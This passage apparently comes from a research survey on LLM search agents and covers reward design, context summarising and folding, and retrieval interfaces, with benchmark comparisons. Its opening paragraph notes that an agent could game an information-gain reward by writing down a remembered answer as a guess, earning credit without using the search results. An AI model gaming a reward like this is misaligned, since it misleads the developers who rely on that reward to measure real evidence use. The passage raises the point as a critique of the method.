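Training on information gain alone worked about as well as training on outcomes, and Wang and colleagues argue from this that information gain resists gaming. The result shows only that accuracy held up. An agent can raise the probability of an answer by writing it down as a guess, so a correct guess from memory would earn information gain without any help from the search results.

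### From Wikipedia questions to long searches

AutoRefine's agents averaged about two searches per question, and many of the rewards above suit such short runs better than long ones. With information gain, leaving aside normalisation, the rewards from one turn through the last search add up to the answer's final probability minus its probability before that turn. If the answer stays improbable for 30 searches and one page then reveals it, every earlier search gets nearly the same credit whether or not it helped, which is close to the problem the reward was meant to solve.

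*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward designed for longer searches. Each synthetic question comes with a list of the facts needed to answer it, and the reward for each turn is the share of those facts that its results support for the first time. The method compares turns from different runs that had already found the same facts, so a late search in a good run isn't compared with the first search of another. Like information gain, this rewards finding evidence more than using it.

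Luo and colleagues also retrained the two Qwen3 models with the outcome reward and with C-GRPO, using their own data. The table gives BrowseComp scores.

| Training | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| Then outcome reward | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Then C-GRPO | 7.0% | 10.4% |
| Then EG-GRPO | 8.0% | 11.1% |

C-GRPO's advantage over the outcome reward shrank to 0.3 points for the 4B model and 0.1 for the 30B model. EG-GRPO's gain of 0.8 points for the 30B model would be only about ten questions on the full benchmark. The gains were larger on easier tests. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, EG-GRPO raised the 4B model's score from 34.8% to 45.9% and the 30B model's from 42.7% to 49.1%.

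Rewards for evidence can help beyond Wikipedia questions, but on the hardest searches the benefit is small or depends on the training setup. Other parts of training seem to matter more for those searches. DR-Tulu2-4B was trained on long simulated searches with a reward only for the answer. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 17.5% for the best 4B model trained with C-GRPO, though DR-Tulu2-4B also started from a newer model.

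## Experiments that change what enters the context

Other researchers leave the answering model unchanged and alter the text it receives. They shorten, summarise or delete search results, or change what the search engine returns. A cleaner context may help the model read better, but most of these interventions also affect how long and how well the agent searches, so a gain can have more than one cause.

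### Cutting out the evidence

Lu and colleagues tested DeepResearch-Slice, their remedy for dilution, in which a small component selects the passages that the answering model reads. They trained the component on examples with known evidence passages. Because it outputs only the start and end positions of passages, it can pick the wrong passage but can't make one up.

With this component, the average score of an unchanged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets rose from 19.1% to 33.0%. Lu and colleagues describe the baseline as the same model reading the full retrieved documents. However, all six baseline scores match, to three decimals, those that Jin and colleagues had already published for this model answering without retrieval. The table compares the two papers.

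| Dataset | Slice's baseline | No retrieval (Jin and colleagues) | RAG (Jin and colleagues) | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.328 |
| TriviaQA | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.585 | 0.575 |
| PopQA | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.392 | 0.368 |
| HotpotQA | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.306 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.282 |
| MuSiQue | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.120 |
| Average | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.320 | 0.330 |

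Six such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the baseline model probably had no documents to read. In that case, most of the 13.9-point gain comes from having documents at all, and cutting out passages adds only about one point to ordinary RAG. This estimate is rough because the two papers may have used different search results. Slice also had an advantage over RAG because its component was trained on NQ and HotpotQA.

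The differences between datasets don't fit the theory well either. If irrelevant text were the main problem, Slice should help most on one-step questions, where a single passage usually has the answer. But it averages 1.8 points below RAG on the three one-step datasets and 3.9 points above it on the three multi-step ones. These scores also come from what Lu and colleagues call clean retrieval, so they don't show how well the method works in the noisy conditions it is meant for.

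### Summarising, discarding and folding

During a long run, old results pile up until they fill the context. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model with a 128,000-token window, more than 20% of BrowseComp runs exceeded that limit. Developers have dealt with this in several ways:

- **Summarising.** When the context is nearly full, a model summarises the run so far. The harness deletes everything except the question and the summary, and the agent continues from there.
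- **Discarding.** The harness deletes old tool calls and results without a summary. In the version that *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes, only the question and a minimal task description remain, and the agent starts again with the rest of its tool budget.
- **Folding.** The agent opens a branch for a subtask, searches there and returns a short message to the main thread. The harness then deletes the steps taken in the branch.

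Discarding earlier context is crude, but it raised the QuarkMedSearch agent's BrowseComp score by 10.6 points, to 57.6%. Developers still use it in late 2026. In the BrowseComp tests for *Jais 3* (2026), for example, the harness removes all earlier tool calls and results once the context reaches 95,000 tokens.

In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested summaries on Tongyi DeepResearch with context windows of different sizes. The ordinary agent had to stop when its window was full, while the other agent could summarise and continue. Both had the same limit on tool calls at each window size, and the limit was higher for larger windows. The table gives BrowseComp scores.

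| Window (tokens) | Tool call limit | Ordinary agent | With summaries | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 40 | 27.7% | 34.5% | 6.8 |
| 48,000 | 60 | 32.8% | 38.2% | 5.4 |
| 64,000 | 80 | 36.3% | 40.3% | 4.0 |
| 96,000 | 100 | 39.8% | 41.0% | 1.2 |
| 128,000 | 120 | 42.2% | 44.5% | 2.3 |

Summaries helped most when the window was small, which suggests that they mainly let the agent continue a search it would otherwise have had to abandon. If their main benefit were removing clutter, we would expect them to help more when the window was large, because a large window holds more clutter.

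Giving the agent room to keep searching was not enough by itself to improve its score. When Wu and colleagues did this by keeping only the latest 22,000 tokens of history, a 30-billion-parameter WebSailor agent scored 10.3% on BrowseComp, below the ordinary agent's 12.8%. With summaries instead, it scored 12.2% when they were written by a Qwen3-30B not trained for the task, 16.0% with a version that was trained for it, and 18.8% with gpt-oss-120B. The agent and the limit of 60 tool calls were the same each time, so what stays in the context clearly matters. But the summarising model also does some of the agent's work, since it has to pick out evidence, identify what is missing and suggest next steps. Part of the gain from gpt-oss-120B may therefore come from adding a stronger model to the system.

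### More searches or better reading

The developers of Step 3.5 Flash, another open model, attribute the success of discarding to repeated attempts. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), discard-all reached 66.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, with 302 steps. The developers note that the ranking of the methods they tried closely followed the number of steps taken. They compare discarding to giving the model several tries. If one try succeeds with probability p and the agent recognises a correct answer when it has one, k independent tries succeed with probability

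1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try succeeds with probability 0.4, at least one of three independent tries would succeed 78% of the time, even though the agent reads no better than before. Real gains would be smaller, because tries at the same question often fail for the same reason.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the confound most closely. The study compared an ordinary agent with agents using seven different methods of managing context, and recorded how each run ended as well as whether the answer was right. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-397B on 100 BrowseComp questions, averaged over five repetitions. "Gave up or unsure" covers runs that ended without a clear answer or with a wrong answer that the agent doubted.

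| Context | Correct | Gave up or unsure | Confident but wrong | Ran out of turns or context | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 35.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Latest three turns kept | 43.8% | 33.8% | 18.2% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| Old results discarded | 44.6% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 13.0% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Folding | 54.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

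Every method raised accuracy and roughly doubled or tripled the number of tool calls. Compared with keeping everything, folding cut the share of runs labeled "gave up or unsure" by 47 points, but it raised the share of correct runs by only 19 points and the share that ran out of turns or context by 30. Confident wrong answers, the failures most likely to involve misread evidence, became only slightly rarer with folding and more common with the other three methods.

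Clearing the context did more here than free up space, since the ordinary agent usually gave up long before filling its 256,000-token window. When Xia and colleagues told it to continue searching, up to twice per run, the share of runs that ended in giving up or doubt fell only from 53.4% to 53.0%. They also found that agents gave up more often when more of their steps had made no progress, even among runs of similar length. A record of failed searches seems to make the agent more likely to stop searching, and removing that record helps more than telling the agent to continue. In such cases, a cleaner context raises accuracy by raising P(retrieved).

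More searching has diminishing returns. When Xia and colleagues lowered the threshold for a summary from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens, tool calls rose from 41.7 to 57.7 per question. Accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, a difference within the variation between repetitions.

Few of these studies hold the number of searches fixed. Most only set the same upper limit for every method:

- Wu and colleagues allowed 60 tool calls in their main tests, but the ordinary agent could run out of context before using them.
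- *AgentSwing* (2026) allowed 400 turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 58.0% on BrowseComp when the harness discarded everything and 52.0% when it kept the last five interactions, but the two may have used different numbers of turns.
- Xia and colleagues allowed 100 turns in the comparison above.

In a further experiment, Xia and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of tool calls. They ran the ordinary agent up to eight times per question, removed answers it was unsure of, and took a majority vote among the rest. They ran agents with managed contexts up to four times. For the same number of tool calls, the best managed agent did better than the ordinary one on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, but not on xbench-DeepSearch, an easier benchmark where agents gave up less often.

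On BrowseComp-Plus, GLM-4.7 scored 80.2% in a single run of about 28 tool calls when the harness kept only the latest three turns in context. Eight ordinary runs, with about 124 calls in total, scored 81.8% after filtering and voting. Managing the context can therefore improve scores by more than the added searches alone would. This doesn't show that the agent reads better, because one long run can build on what it has already found, while separate runs each start from nothing. To test reading alone, researchers would have to stop a run, clear some copies of its context but not others, and have the model answer from each copy without further searching.

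### What a summary loses

A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what will matter. Suppose the agent looking for the bread publication still believes the publication is about fermented foods. The bread abstract appears in a list of results, but the summary omits it because it doesn't fit that belief. Twenty searches later, the agent has given up on fermented foods, but the abstract is no longer in its context. Liu and colleagues' rule would count this as a utilization gap, even though the harness had deleted the document.

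In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an untrained Seed-OSS-36B on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The test is useful because one of their agents could keep its whole history.

| Context | Correct | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-token window, nothing removed | 28.6% | 3.8 |
| 32,000-token window, summaries | 38.6% | 17.4 |
| 32,000-token window, folding | 42.0% | 12.9 |
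| 327,000-token window, nothing removed | 47.8% | 10.8 |

Summaries and folding were much better than stopping when a small window was full, but worse than keeping the full history. The agent with summaries made the most tool calls and still scored 9.2 points lower than the agent with the full history, so it either lost useful information or spent calls finding it again. The agent with folding scored only 5.8 points lower, perhaps because it chose where each branch ended, whereas the summaries came whenever the window was full. That 5.8-point difference is about nine questions, so it may partly be chance.

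These results seem to conflict with those of Xia and colleagues, whose agents did better after losing part of their history. The studies differ in their models and in the reasons for stopping. A history full of dead ends can make an agent perform worse, but it can also contain the page the agent needs later. After reinforcement learning with rewards designed for folding, Sun and colleagues' agent reached 62.0%, compared with 54.0% for a trained agent with the full history, though it also made almost twice as many tool calls (19.2 against 10.2).

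Newer designs try to clear the context without losing anything permanently. In *Folio* (2026), the harness replaces old results with an outline in which each entry has a handle. The agent can use a handle to reopen a result, or search the text of everything the harness has removed. The agent also keeps a file of findings, each with the handle of its source, and the harness adds this file after the outline every time it clears the context. In *CTXAgent* (2026), the agent decides when to clear its context. It can replace a result with a one-line note or archive a stretch of work under its own summary, with an index for recalling the archived results. Both designs still require the agent to realise that something removed from the context is relevant again.

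### A corpus outside the context

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the whole input as a variable in a Python program instead of placing it in the model's context. The model receives only a short description of the input, such as its length and first few characters. It then writes code to examine the text, for example by searching for a name or cutting the text into pieces. The code can also send each piece to another language model with a question and store the replies. Only a shortened version of what the code prints enters the main model's context.

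The test used 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, each with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. These documents always included the evidence. All the systems in the table used GPT-5 as their main model.

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Agent with BM25 search | 51.0% |
| Reading everything in portions, with summaries | 70.5% |
| Corpus as a variable, code only | 88.0% |
| Corpus as a variable, code and calls to another model | 91.3% |
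| OpenCode, a general coding agent, with the corpus in a file | 94.0% |

Most of the advantage came from keeping the corpus outside the context and querying it with code. Calls to another model, which give the method its name, added only 3.3 points, or five questions, and an ordinary coding agent did slightly better without the method. Summaries scored low partly because the test used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write them, to save money.

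The search baseline also looks weak. In the original BrowseComp-Plus tests, GPT-5 with BM25 scored 55.9% on the full collection, which is a hundred times larger than the one used here. The small collection should have been easier, especially because Zhang and colleagues filled it with random documents. On average, a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one of a question's 76 or so distractors. The test shows that models can find evidence in millions of tokens of mostly unrelated text, but it reveals little about how they handle documents that only look relevant.

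This approach also depends on the model writing code that works. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the main model, the system that could call another model scored only 44.7%, and Zhang and colleagues found many more syntax errors in its code than in GPT-5's. Allowing calls within calls raised the score to 68.0%, but on a task that requires labelling almost every line of the input, it lowered the score from 48.0% to 26.0%. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that deeper nesting can lead to redundant calls, malformed output and very high token use.

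### Counts instead of passages

A search engine normally returns text even when the agent only needs to know whether a clue narrows the search. INDEXACT, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, introduced in October, separates narrowing a search from reading. The agent might proceed like this:

1. It filters the whole corpus for documents that contain "bread" near "history". The index returns a reference to this set and the number of documents in it, but no text.
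2. It filters the set again for "ritual". A count of zero would suggest that the condition is too strict, and an almost unchanged count that it is useless.
3. It combines the set with earlier ones, keeping the documents they share or removing those it has ruled out.
4. When the set is small enough, it ranks the documents and asks for the text around the matching words.

The researchers compared INDEXACT with other interfaces on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using GPT-5.4 nano for every interface. Evidence coverage is the share of evidence documents from which the agent saw any text. Live context is the average length of the history at each step.

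| Interface | Correct | Evidence coverage | Live context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural retriever | 48.2% | 54.4% | 24,543 |
| Text-matching commands on the raw files (DCI-Agent-Lite) | 63.0% | 43.6% | 30,161 |
| The same kind of commands on retrieved documents (DR-DCI) | 67.2% | 46.6% | 22,435 |
| The same kind of commands, with matches ordered by relevance (RARG) | 69.4% | 57.2% | 27,896 |
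| INDEXACT | 73.5% | 60.7% | 13,960 |

INDEXACT was the most accurate and also found the most evidence, so better searching could explain its lead. The middle rows are more informative because DR-DCI's agent saw text from fewer evidence documents than the agent with the neural retriever, yet its accuracy was 19 points higher. This suggests that the choice of passage matters a great deal. A text-matching command shows the lines that contain a clue, while a retriever may show another part of the same page, as in the evidence-delivery gap described earlier. Coverage is a crude measure, though, because it gives gold documents the same weight as other evidence documents.

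In tests on 100 questions, three changes to INDEXACT each lowered its accuracy from 74%. Replacing exact counts with a message indicating only whether a set was empty lowered accuracy to 62%, even though the agent then read more source text. Adding short text previews to every filtering step lowered accuracy to 70% and coverage from 63.9% to 52.5%. The agent made fewer calls with previews, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it settled on an answer too early. Preventing the agent from reusing earlier sets lowered accuracy to 66%. It still made almost as many model calls (42.2 compared with 42.9), so search length can't explain that drop. The version without exact counts had a slightly shorter context than the full version, so shortening the context didn't in itself improve accuracy.

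### A retriever that uses the agent's reasoning

*AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever that changes only what the search engine receives. An ordinary retriever gets the query without the reasoning that the agent wrote before it. AgentIR combines the two into one numerical representation and compares it with the documents. In one run, the agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary retriever treated this as a search for video game studios, although the agent's reasoning mentioned a composer, a Grammy and progressive house music.

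To train the retriever, Chen and colleagues ran an agent on questions with known supporting documents. At each search, they added the supporting documents to the top 50 results and had a language model rank them all, given the current query, the full question and its answer. They used the top document as a positive example and the bottom seven as negative ones. They kept only runs that ended in a correct answer, which left 5,238 training examples.

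The table shows results on BrowseComp-Plus with an unchanged Tongyi DeepResearch.

| Retriever | Correct | Recall | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 48.7% | 59.9% | 31.0 |
| With reasoning, no training | 55.5% | 66.1% | 29.2 |
| With training, no reasoning | 59.4% | 70.0% | 28.0 |
| AgentIR, with both | 66.3% | 78.9% | 25.9 |

Extra searching can't explain the gain here, because the agent made fewer searches. Accuracy rose by 0.93 points for each point of recall, which is within the range for BrowseComp-Plus agents when a neural retriever replaced BM25. This is good evidence that the agent had failed on many questions because it lacked the documents. AgentIR raised gpt-oss-120B's score by 19 points and GLM-4.7's by 14, although its training data came only from Tongyi DeepResearch. However, reasoning without training raised GLM-4.7's score only from 50.5% to 50.9%.

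Giving the retriever more of the history made it worse. A version trained on recent reasoning, queries and retrieved documents scored 60.0%, little better than one trained on the query alone. Chen and colleagues found that the latest reasoning already repeats more than 40% of the clues mentioned so far, while earlier reasoning adds many wrong guesses. When the retrieved documents are included, irrelevant results also influence the next search. In 11.5% of those runs, the agent stopped after an average of 37 searches without finding any evidence documents.
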